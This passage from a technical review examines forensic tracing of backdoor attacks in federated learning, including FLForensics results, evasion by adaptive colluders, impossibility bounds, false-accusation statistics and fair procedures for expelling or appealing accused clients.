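FLForensics made no errors in 11 of the 15 tests. In the other four, it accused six honest clients and missed three colluders in total. These results are much better than those of the detectors that work during training, but FLForensics has the advantage of receiving an input known to come from the attack. Jia and colleagues chose one such input at random for each data set, so the table gives little evidence of how much the result depends on the input.

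The unrelated input accounts for much of the success. A variant that used only s found all the colluders on CIFAR-10 under the scaling attack, but it also flagged 10 of the 80 honest clients (12.5%). Each label's images went mainly to one group of about ten clients, so those ten were probably the group that held most of the target label's images.

Jia and colleagues also adapted *Poison Forensics* and GAS to federated learning and let both methods use the clients' training data, which a real server would not have. On CIFAR-10 under the scaling attack, both wrongly flagged the same share of honest clients as the one-score variant did. On MNIST, the adapted GAS wrongly flagged 41% of honest clients and missed 95% of the colluders.

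FLForensics could also be useful in centralised training. In a test on unbalanced data, where 10% of the training images carried a trigger, it treated each image as a client. It wrongly flagged 0.8% of the clean images as poisoned, compared with about 19% for *Poison Forensics*.

Harder conditions mostly led to missed colluders rather than false accusations. With 40% of the clients malicious, FLForensics missed 2 of 40 colluders and accused no honest clients. When 70% of each label's images went to one group instead of 50%, it missed 3 of 20 colluders and again accused no honest clients. An exception was FLAME, which weakened the backdoor. With FLAME in place of plain averaging, FLForensics falsely accused 10% of honest clients under the edge attack on CIFAR-10, up from none.

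Jia and colleagues found FLForensics ineffective against untargeted attacks. These attacks cause errors on ordinary inputs, so the reported input and the unrelated one give similar scores. FLForensics did find every colluder in a clean-label attack, but it also accused 5 of the 80 honest clients. In that attack, the colluders altered pictures of cats so that the model represented them internally like dogs, but kept the label "cat".

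*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) argues that attack studies usually assume 20% to 50% malicious clients and fixed participation, conditions that are rare in real systems. These tests make the same assumptions. FLForensics is also hard to apply to small groups because its smallest permitted cluster had seven members. The eight colluders on ImageNet-Fruits barely met that minimum, and Jia and colleagues entered every client's scores twice before clustering. A consortium of ten hospitals with two colluders would need a different setting, and none of the tests was that small.

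### Attackers who adapt

Colluders who know about FLForensics can change their attack to avoid it. Jia and colleagues tried several such changes on CIFAR-10, all based on the scaling attack:

| Version of the attack | Attack success | False accusation rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| Each colluder attacks with 50% probability per round | 55% | 1.3% | 10% |
| Each colluder attacks with 20% probability per round | 20% | 1.3% | 35% |
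| All attack in every tenth round | 12% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Trigger in a random place | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| White square of 3×3 pixels as trigger | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| White square of 2×2 pixels as trigger | 0.1% | 12.5% | 100% |

They conclude that an attack that evades FLForensics does little harm. The most extreme results support this. When the colluders used a 2×2 trigger, FLForensics missed all 20 of them, but the attack almost never worked. A 3×3 trigger worked only 14% of the time, and FLForensics still caught all 20.

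The results in the middle of the table are less reassuring. Colluders who attacked with 20% probability kept a backdoor that worked on one triggered image in five, and 7 of the 20 escaped. A 20% success rate would still matter in a model that screens for melanoma.

The dilemma also does not protect honest clients. With the 2×2 trigger, the server accused ten honest clients and no colluders. The attack had failed, so the wrong answer was probably an ordinary mistake, and the threshold rule flagged the most suspicious cluster. The check on the input is meant for this situation and might have prevented the accusations, but the reported figures are based on the assumption that the input was a genuine attack.

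Timing could be a more serious weakness. The server stored updates from every tenth round, and in the tests with regular pauses, the colluders attacked every second, fifth or tenth round. Ten is a multiple of all three, so if the server and the colluders started counting from the same round, the colluders attacked in every stored round. An attacker who knew the schedule could send honest updates in the stored rounds and attack in the other nine out of ten, so the stored updates would contain no attack. As with random audits, the server can make this harder by choosing which rounds to store at random after the updates arrive.

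### Retraining without the accused

After an accusation, the server can train a new model without the accused clients. Jia and colleagues did this for the edge attack on CIFAR-10, where FLForensics had missed 2 of the 20 colluders. The attack's success rate fell from 17.4% to 5.6%, and accuracy rose from 81.9% to 82.8%.

Two remaining colluders did little damage here, but missed colluders can undo a repair. Schoepf (2024) warns in *Potion* that even retraining from scratch brings a backdoor back if some poisoned examples remain undiscovered. Retraining can also be impractical if some clients have left. For this step, Jia and colleagues recommend FedRecover, which uses stored information from the original training to rebuild the model with much less work for the clients.

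False accusations can also make the repaired model less accurate. If the server excludes the ten clients that hold most of the bird pictures, the new model may be free of the backdoor but worse at recognising birds.

### Storage and secure aggregation

For CIFAR-10, storing the updates from 100 clients at 150 checkpoints took up 15.22 GB. That is about 1 MB per update, because the model had only roughly 250,000 parameters. The same number of updates for a model with a billion parameters would take up about 60 TB at four bytes per parameter. In the experiments, storing 50 checkpoints instead of 150 caused no errors, but with only ten, the server accused 3 of the 80 honest clients.

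FLForensics still made no errors when the server selected only 10% of clients per round, but the server stored every round so that each client appeared in many of the stored rounds. A phone that takes part in training only once would leave at most one update to judge it by.

Stored updates are also a privacy risk. Jia and colleagues assume that nobody breaks into the server. If someone does after training, they get every client's updates, which the server would otherwise no longer have.

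Secure aggregation conflicts with the method more directly, because the server never sees the individual updates that the formula requires. The server could still multiply the gradient by the sum of the original updates to get the sum of all the scores, but this would show only how far the clients together pushed the model towards the wrong answer, not which of them did so. Asking each client to calculate its own score would bring back the problem of self-evaluation, unless the client had committed to its updates and could prove that it calculated the score from them correctly.

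Rose and colleagues avoid this conflict by moving training from the clients to several servers. In UTrace, data owners split their data into encrypted shares for these servers, which jointly train the model and can later search the data, both without seeing it. The system scores each owner by the training examples whose gradients best match the wrong answer, so a few poisoned examples aren't obscured by thousands of clean ones. To save space, it stores only compressed gradients from the model's last layer. This works for owners willing to hand over encrypted data, but it gives up the basic arrangement of federated learning, in which each client trains on its own machine.

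### Other ways to trace a prediction

*TraceFL* (2023) traces a wrong answer through the model's neurons instead of its loss. It finds the neurons that most influenced the answer, estimates how much each client contributed to them, and totals each client's contributions. The method can also explain correct answers, so a high contribution does not by itself suggest an attack.

Such methods depend on stored records, which limits where they can be used. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), which deals with backdoors in code-completion models, notes that forensic methods for federated learning typically need gradient information saved during training. Developers of code-completion models don't save this information, so these methods can't trace those models' failures.

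Another option is to look for the failure before deployment. *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks* (2026) probes clients' models with test inputs during training. The clients are drones that learn to recognise fake satellite signals. The coordinator builds a set of test inputs for each signal feature that helps to tell real signals from fake ones, so it doesn't need to know which of these features carries the trigger.

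In three runs of 12 rounds, with two compromised drones among ten, the method flagged both compromised drones in every round. It flagged an honest drone once in 288 chances. The coordinator gave the compromised drones no weight in the model. The wrongly flagged drone lost some influence for that round but stayed in the training. The test inputs cover only the features that the coordinator thought to check, whereas FLForensics can start from a failure that nobody expected.

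## The risk of accusing honest clients

Recomputation and cryptographic proofs don't expose poisoned private data, so the server often has to judge clients by their updates or the apparent effect of those updates. As a result, it will accuse some honest clients.

### When two groups send the same updates

Five hospitals in a project might specialise in a rare disease, so their updates would differ from everyone else's. In an otherwise identical project, five colluders could send exactly what such hospitals would send. The server would receive updates with the same distribution in both projects, so any rule that uses only the updates would be as likely to accuse the honest hospitals as the colluders.

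The false accusation rate among these five clients is p in the first project, and the miss rate is 1 − p in the second. The two rates add up to 1 under any rule, so a server that accused clients by flipping a coin would do equally well. More rounds don't help as long as the colluders keep up the imitation.

An imperfect imitation gives the server a little evidence. Let d be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two groups' probabilities of producing any set of observations. It is 0 for a perfect imitation and 1 for groups that never overlap. The fraction of honest clients accused plus the fraction of colluders missed is at least 1 − d. If d is 0.02 in each round, it is at most 0.2 over ten rounds combined, so a rule that accuses 5% of honest clients must miss at least 75% of the colluders.

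Colluders who send plausible updates can still do harm. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes a "mimic" attack in which all the colluders copy one honest client. ("Byzantine" is the technical term for participants that may send anything.) The model learns too much from that client's data at the expense of everyone else's. With 5 colluders among 25 clients and non-IID data, a model trained with the median recognised only 64% of handwritten digits, compared with 91% when the data was IID. Six identical updates would be easy to notice, but they wouldn't show which client computed the original, and the colluders could vary their copies slightly.

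The same ambiguity limits how good the model can be. Suppose a model has one parameter and five clients, and the best value is 0 for four clients' data and 1 for the fifth's. If all five are honest, the best compromise is 0.2. If the fifth is an attacker, the best value is 0. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so any value it chooses will be at least 0.1 from the right one in at least one case.

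Karimireddy and colleagues prove a general version. In the worst case, no algorithm can push the squared length of the model's remaining gradient, which is zero at the best model, below a constant times

δ × ζ²

where δ is the share of malicious clients and ζ² limits how far honest clients' gradients differ from their average. More training does not lower this bound. It disappears only if there are no attackers or the honest clients' gradients agree. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) restates the result as a limit on any distributed algorithm, and *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) concludes that no meaningful guarantee is possible unless something bounds the differences between honest clients.

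If half the clients or more may be malicious, the proof is even shorter. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) considers a case where half the clients want the parameter to be −1 and the other half want it to be 1. Either half could be the honest one, so a reliable algorithm would have to return a value within 0.5 of both −1 and 1, which is impossible.

Karimireddy and colleagues also found an exception for models with enough parameters to fit every honest client's data at once. Honest gradients then all shrink towards zero late in training, so an update that still pulls the model elsewhere stands out. This protects the model but does not identify a colluder that imitates an honest client, because the colluder's updates shrink too.

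### Information that breaks the tie

The server needs information beyond the updates to tell honest clients from colluding ones. Shared training data helps most, because it allows updates to be recomputed. Gorbunov and colleagues note that without it, the impossibility result would apply to their protocol. A reported failure also helps, because the server then knows which behaviour to look for. An inspector can also visit the hospital to check that the unusual patients exist.

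A small trusted data set can partly help the server tell honest clients from attackers. In *FUSE*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a form of training that gives extra weight to clients for whom the model performs badly. Each client multiplies its update by its own loss, so an honest client with difficult data sends a large update, just as an attacker might. The server holds 20 labelled examples of each class and calculates the update that each class would produce. An honest update should be roughly a mixture of these, with no negative weights. FUSE first rejects updates whose mixture is implausibly large, then those that no mixture fits well.

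An attacker can stay within these limits by sending a plausible mixture of a plausible size. In a test on CIFAR-10, such an attack reduced accuracy from 82.4% to 65.6%. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their measurements can prove malice in this case. The trusted examples shrink the ambiguous region but do not eliminate it.

### How many of the accused are guilty

Even a detector that usually tells colluders from honest clients can accuse mostly honest clients if colluders are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 clients collude, and a detector catches 95% of colluders but also accuses 5% of honest clients. It would accuse 19 colluders and 49 of the 980 honest clients, so only 28% of the accused would be guilty.

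The table shows how this share changes with the number of colluders while the detector stays the same.

| Colluders among 1,000 clients | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share of the accused who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 300 | 285 | 35 | 89% |

If 30% of clients collude, as Dou and colleagues assumed, nearly nine in ten of this detector's accusations would be right, but in a project with 2% colluders, most would be against honest clients. Operators rarely know which row of the table applies to their project.

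### Why repeated flags can mislead

A natural remedy is to accuse a client only after three flags in three rounds. If errors are independent from round to round, the expected numbers are

20 × 0.95³ ≈ 17 correct accusations

980 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.1 false accusations

and more than 99% of the accused are guilty. But an honest client usually trains on the same data every round. If a hospital's rare cases triggered the first flag, they will probably trigger the second and third.

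Suppose 40 of the honest clients have unusual data and get flagged 90% of the time, while the other 940 get flagged about 1.4% of the time. The average is still 5%, so a single round still produces 49 false accusations. But after three rounds, 40 × 0.9³ ≈ 29 honest clients have three flags. Only 17 of the 46 clients accused under the rule, or 37%, are then colluders.

A calculation that gives every honest client the average flag rate underestimates false accusations whenever some honest clients are more prone to flags than others. If client i's chance of a flag is a(i) in each round, its chance of three flags is a(i)³, and the average of these cubes is larger than the cube of the average rate unless all the rates are equal.

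Colluders can also break the independence assumption by pausing their attack. A colluder that attacks in half the rounds may never be flagged three times in a row, but an honest hospital flagged because of its unusual patients can't avoid repeated flags this way.

A second flag adds more evidence if the server changes, for example, the test data, the other clients in the group or the detection method. Two detectors that both measure distance from the average would make the same mistake about a hospital.

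### Confidence in a whole group

When a server accuses several clients of colluding, it is less likely to be right about all of them than about any one of them. Suppose it accuses five clients, each 90% likely to be guilty. If these probabilities are independent, the chance that all five are guilty is only 0.9⁵, or 59%. For that chance to reach 95%, each client would have to be about 99% likely to be guilty.

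If five accused clients are each 90% likely to be guilty, but these probabilities are not independent, the probability that all five are guilty can be anywhere from 50% to 90%. It is 50% if at most one of them can be innocent, and 90% if they are all guilty or all innocent together. The 90% case is realistic when the evidence is that the five resemble one another, because either they coordinated or they have similar data. The server is then more likely to be right about all five than it would be under independence, but the chance that all five are innocent is also higher, at 10% instead of 1 in 100,000.

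The list may also be incomplete. If ten other clients are each 5% likely to be guilty, there is a 60% chance that none is. Assuming independence throughout, the chance that the five accused clients are exactly the colluders is 0.59 × 0.60, or about 35%.

Excluding five clients to repair the model can be acceptable when the expected number of colluders among them is 4.5, but a consortium that publicly accuses five hospitals of conspiring needs to be confident that all five colluded.

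### Controlling errors over many clients and rounds

Statisticians have several ways to set a threshold in advance. The Neyman-Pearson approach fixes the false accusation rate and then looks for the test that catches the most colluders at that rate. If the server knew how likely each score was for both kinds of client, the best test would accuse clients for whom the ratio

P(score | colluder) / P(score | honest)

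exceeds a threshold. A server seldom knows how colluders will behave, but it needs only the honest distribution to control false accusations.

A false-accusation rate that is acceptable for one test can be far too high for a long project. If the server tests 1,000 clients in each of 100 rounds, it runs 100,000 tests. To keep the chance of even one false accusation below 5%, it can divide 5% by the number of tests, which gives an allowed rate of 1 in 2 million per test. This is called the Bonferroni correction, and it works regardless of how the errors depend on one another.

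But a stricter threshold also misses many more colluders. Suppose honest scores follow a bell curve, and a colluder's score is on average three standard deviations higher. In any one round, a 5% threshold catches this colluder 91% of the time, while a threshold of 1 in 2 million does so only 3% of the time.

A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of accusations that are false, counted as zero when the server accuses nobody. In the standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, each client gets a p-value, the probability that an honest client would score at least as high. The server ranks the m clients from the lowest p-value to the highest and finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most k/m times the chosen rate. It then accuses the first k clients.

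Suppose the five lowest p-values among ten clients are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.035 and 0.06, the others are above 0.2, and the chosen rate is 10%. The limits for the first five ranks are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The fourth value is the last one within its limit, so the server accuses four clients. Bonferroni's correction at 10% would accuse only two.

The guarantee holds for independent p-values and for some kinds of positive dependence. If the dependence could take any form, the server has to divide each limit by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m. For ten clients this sum is about 2.9, and the procedure then accuses only two clients in the example. In a project with no colluders, every accusation is false, so controlling the rate at 10% means the chance that the server accuses anyone is at most 10%. Rules that always exclude at least one client cannot meet this condition.

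All of this requires valid p-values, and conformal methods provide them without assuming a bell curve. The server scores m reference clients that it knows to be honest and calculates, for each new client,

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high) / (m + 1)

With 99 reference clients, a new client that scores above all of them has a p-value of 1/100. If it is honest and interchangeable with the reference clients, the chance of a p-value this low is at most 1%. *DiFR* similarly sets its threshold from pooled honest results.

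Hospitals are harder to calibrate than processors because a hospital with a rare patient population is not interchangeable with ordinary ones. The promised 5% false-accusation rate is also an average over all honest clients, so a server could meet it while accusing none of 950 ordinary clients and all 50 with rare data. Comparing each client only with reference clients of the same type would prevent this, but a p-value of 5% requires at least 19 of them. If only four comparable hospitals exist, the lowest possible p-value is 1/5, so the server can't accuse such a hospital at the 5% level. Colluders who can pass as part of a rare group would get the same protection.

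Many federated learning defences set a quota of updates to reject instead of an error rate. FUSE, for example, rejects one update for each attacker the operator expects. Sun and colleagues kept the quota at four on MNIST while reducing the actual number of attackers from four to zero. Accuracy stayed stable, but the defence used the spare rejections on honest clients. In the worst case, badly served clients kept 61% of the weight meant for them, down from 84%.

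### Steering suspicion towards honest clients

Colluders may want the server to accuse honest clients, because each wrongful exclusion increases the colluders' share of the remaining group. They can file false reports, which the procedures for accusations between participants penalise. They can also frame a client statistically, without filing a report, by changing the comparison that makes a client look suspicious.

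Colluding clients can resemble an honest client so closely that a similarity test groups it with them, which is a side effect of the mimic attack. They can also shift the range of updates the server treats as normal, so that an honest client near the edge of that range falls outside it. Clients with rare data are the easiest to frame because they start closest to the threshold.

The server can test for this by repeating its analysis with different clients left out. If the evidence against a hospital disappears whenever the other suspects are left out, it depends on the hospital's similarity to them, and the server needs other evidence. Trusted data gives the server a reference point that colluders can't influence. Recomputation is safer still, because the server compares a client's update only with the correct result for that client.

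### Who is wrongly excluded

*A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) reports Touat and colleagues' finding that robust methods can filter out honest clients with statistically rare data, which particularly affects minority groups. Most of the direct evidence concerns rules that discard or discount updates without accusing any client, but the model loses the same information either way.

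Karimireddy and colleagues showed this effect without any attackers. They trained a digit classifier with 20 honest clients on data in which each successive digit was rarer than the last. On non-IID data, plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, the geometric median 82.6% and the median 80.4%. They say that accuracy below 90% means the model learned only the two or three most common digits. Averaging the updates in random pairs before taking the median raised its accuracy to 95.6%. Pairing makes updates more alike, but an attacker then corrupts its pair's average, and the server can't tell which of the two clients is responsible.

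Larger clients can be excluded too. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested robust rules on medical data that kept its real division between institutions: heart disease records from four hospitals, breast cancer records from six regions and ISIC2019 skin images from six centres. The median, trimmed mean and similar rules gave the least influence to institutions whose updates were furthest from the rest.

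On the heart data, the median gave Switzerland, the smallest hospital with 30 training patients, half the influence of an equal share. On ISIC2019, it gave about half an equal share to the largest centre, which held 53% of the training images. Overall accuracy on ISIC2019, averaged over the types of lesion, fell from 49.6% with plain averaging to 44.3% with the median. Krum, which keeps a single update, reached only 23.2%. On the heart data, however, the median raised accuracy from 70.9% to 72.8%, so discounting an unusual hospital doesn't always harm the model.

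Exclusion also affects the hospital's own patients. Malkani trained models without each institution in turn and tested them on that institution's patients. Performance fell by as much as 34 percentage points on the heart data and 42 on ISIC2019. The models were simple and some of the patient groups were very small, but these figures suggest that an expelled hospital can lose much of the benefit it joined for.

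Sun and colleagues measured directly which honest clients get rejected. They compared how FUSE, H-nobs and BOBA treated the fifth of honest updates from the clients the model served worst. H-nobs rejects the largest updates. BOBA, like FUSE, looks for mixtures of classes, but it does not allow for the extra weighting. The comparison covers three image data sets and one of news articles.

| Method | Badly served honest clients rejected, average | The same, under the worst attack | Colluders rejected, average |
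|---|---|---|---|
| H-nobs | 22–36% | 70–92% | 61–69% |
| BOBA | 0–6% | 0–22% | 14–37% |
| FUSE | 0–10% | 0–68% | 86–100% |

H-nobs misclassifies badly served clients as attackers, and BOBA avoids this mainly by rejecting few updates of any kind. FUSE does well on average, but it must reject a fixed number of updates, so it rejects honest clients when it misses colluders. In its worst result, under the "A little is enough" attack on news articles, it missed all four colluders in each round and rejected four of the ten honest clients instead, a false accusation rate of 40%.

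An undefended attack can harm rare groups more than a defence that sometimes excludes them. In an experiment in *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), a model trained with plain averaging under attack almost stopped detecting the rarer class, with an F1 score of 0.03. Robust aggregation raised the score to 0.39, compared with 0.72 for plain averaging without an attack. FedGT's results on ISIC2019 were similarly mixed.

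### Matching the response to the evidence

A response that costs an honest client little can rest on weak evidence, while a severe one needs much more.

| Response | What an honest client loses | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower weight | Some influence on the model | An unusual update |
| Further testing | Time, and perhaps some privacy | A score above a calibrated threshold |
| Suspension | Its place for a limited time | Agreement between two different kinds of test |
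| Expulsion | The shared model and its future benefits | A failed recomputation, or a traced contribution to harm with innocent causes ruled out |
| Financial penalty | Money and reputation | Proof that an outsider can check, and evidence of fault |

A server can limit every client's influence without accusing anyone. Centered clipping does this by limiting how far any update can pull the average. In Malkani's tests without an attack, it stayed within 0.2 points of plain averaging on the cancer and skin data and did better on the heart data. When the largest hospital attacked, clipping kept the damage below 3 points on the heart and skin data, but the damage was almost 9 points on the cancer data.

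A detector with many false alarms is well suited to choosing which clients to test further. In the example with 1,000 clients, the server would need to examine only 68 of them to find 19 of the 20 colluders. If a different test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, it would flag 18 of those colluders and two or three honest clients, so about 88% of the clients still accused would be guilty. That could justify suspending them while someone investigates, but two or three honest clients would be suspended too.

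Malkani's measurements also allow a rough calculation of when expulsion pays. Let D be the accuracy lost when an honest hospital's data is missing, and A the extra damage when a malicious hospital stays. A malicious hospital contributes no honest data in either case, so keeping it costs only A. If p is the probability that it is guilty, expulsion helps the model when p × A is greater than (1 − p) × D, which means

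p > D / (D + A)

| Hospital or region, and aggregation rule | D, in points | A, in points | Expel only if guilt is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast (cancer), plain average | 3.8 | 18.8 | 17% |
| Largest centre (skin), plain average | 10.6 | 8.5 | 55% |
| Largest centre (skin), median | 7.5 | 3.8 | 66% |
| Hungary (heart), median | 17.6 | 1.6 | 92% |

A good defence reduces the harm a malicious member can do, so it raises the threshold for expulsion. These thresholds are based only on the model's average performance under attacks that degrade it generally. A backdoor could justify expelling a member sooner, while the loss to the expelled hospital's own patients is a reason to wait.

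Expulsion is also hard to reverse, so it should not follow automatically from a count of bad results. Zhao and colleagues' system expels clients this way, and even the 5% limit they claim on false accusations would allow it to expel 49 of 980 honest clients.

A failed recomputation may justify withholding a client's pay whatever the cause, but fining the client for sabotage requires evidence of intent, which updates alone can't provide.

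### A right to contest

An accused client needs to know what the server measured, which threshold it applied and how often honest clients exceed that threshold. It should also learn how many clients and rounds the server tested, because a result that would occur by chance once in 1,000 tests is not surprising after 100,000. The server can disclose all this without showing the client anyone else's updates.

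The client can then offer an explanation that someone can check. A hospital might show that it installed a new scanner in the week its updates changed, or that it treats most of the region's cases of a disease. The server could compare the hospital with others that have similar patients, or repeat the analysis on new test data. If the client published commitments to its updates, both sides can confirm that they are arguing about the same records.

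Someone other than the server's operator should decide the case, particularly if the operator saves money by withholding payment. In a medical project, an independent auditor could inspect the disputed scans and labels inside the hospital, without the data leaving. This is intrusive for an honest client, but it can distinguish honest clients with unusual data from fake ones when their updates alone cannot. The specialist hospital can show the auditor that real patients are behind its unusual updates, which a fake client imitating such a hospital could not do.

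The appeal also needs a deadline and a remedy. During a suspension, the hospital could keep using the last shared model so that the dispute doesn't affect its patients. If the accusation fails, the server should restore the hospital's pay and place, and record the case as a false alarm. The server can use these records to calibrate its threshold for honest clients with rare data.
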